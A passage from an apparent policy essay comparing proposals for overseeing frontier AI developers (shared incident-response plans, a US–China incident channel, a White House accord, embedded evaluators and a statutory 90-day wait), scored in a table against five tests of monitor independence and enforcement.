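Another 2026 proposal would require no new powers. Institutions would write down what they would do if certain events occurred, and share these plans with each other in advance. This could reveal circular plans, which are much easier to find before an incident than during one. For example, a developer might discover that it plans to call the safety institute, which plans to wait for the regulator, which plans to wait for the developer's report.

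The exchange could also help rivals delay together. Suppose detailed plans led each developer to put the chance that the other would delay at 60 per cent instead of 40. Both could then sensibly wait in the earlier two-developer game. But a company can change or ignore its plan, so the others should treat it only as evidence of its intentions, though the evidence is stronger if the company has rehearsed the plan.

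China's national emergency plan, as revised in 2025, names AI safety among the risks that officials should prepare for. American and Chinese officials could exchange short plans for the incident channel they agreed on in September. The plans would list which events would lead each side to call and who would answer, and neither side would have to reveal how its models work.

### How the proposals do on the five tests

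| Proposal | Can the monitor see? | Can it rule? | Must anyone answer? | Is a response attached? | Are money and tenure safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | What the company shows its auditor | No | The board committee, with no deadline | The company must fix faults | No: the company hires the auditor |
| METR inside Anthropic | Very well, by invitation | No | No | No | Partly: donors pay, but Anthropic controls access |
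| Amodei's outline | Yes, by law | Yes | Yes, if it blocks a model | Yes | Depends on the agency |
| Exchange of response plans | No | No | No | Yes, but voluntary | No change |

Amodei's 90-day wait would follow automatically, and automatic responses worked best in other fields. Its length is also hard to manipulate because anyone can count the days, although a developer might dispute when the count should begin. The industry-funded body would set money aside before anyone needed it, as the Bangladesh flood scheme did. The accord has neither an automatic response nor money set aside in advance. Like the EU's deficit rules, it leaves the hardest step to the people it is supposed to restrain.

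The American bank rules generally require a second body to approve exceptions, but none of these proposals clearly does. This requirement would be easy to add to Amodei's outline. The agency could then shorten a wait only if the embedded evaluators agreed in writing.
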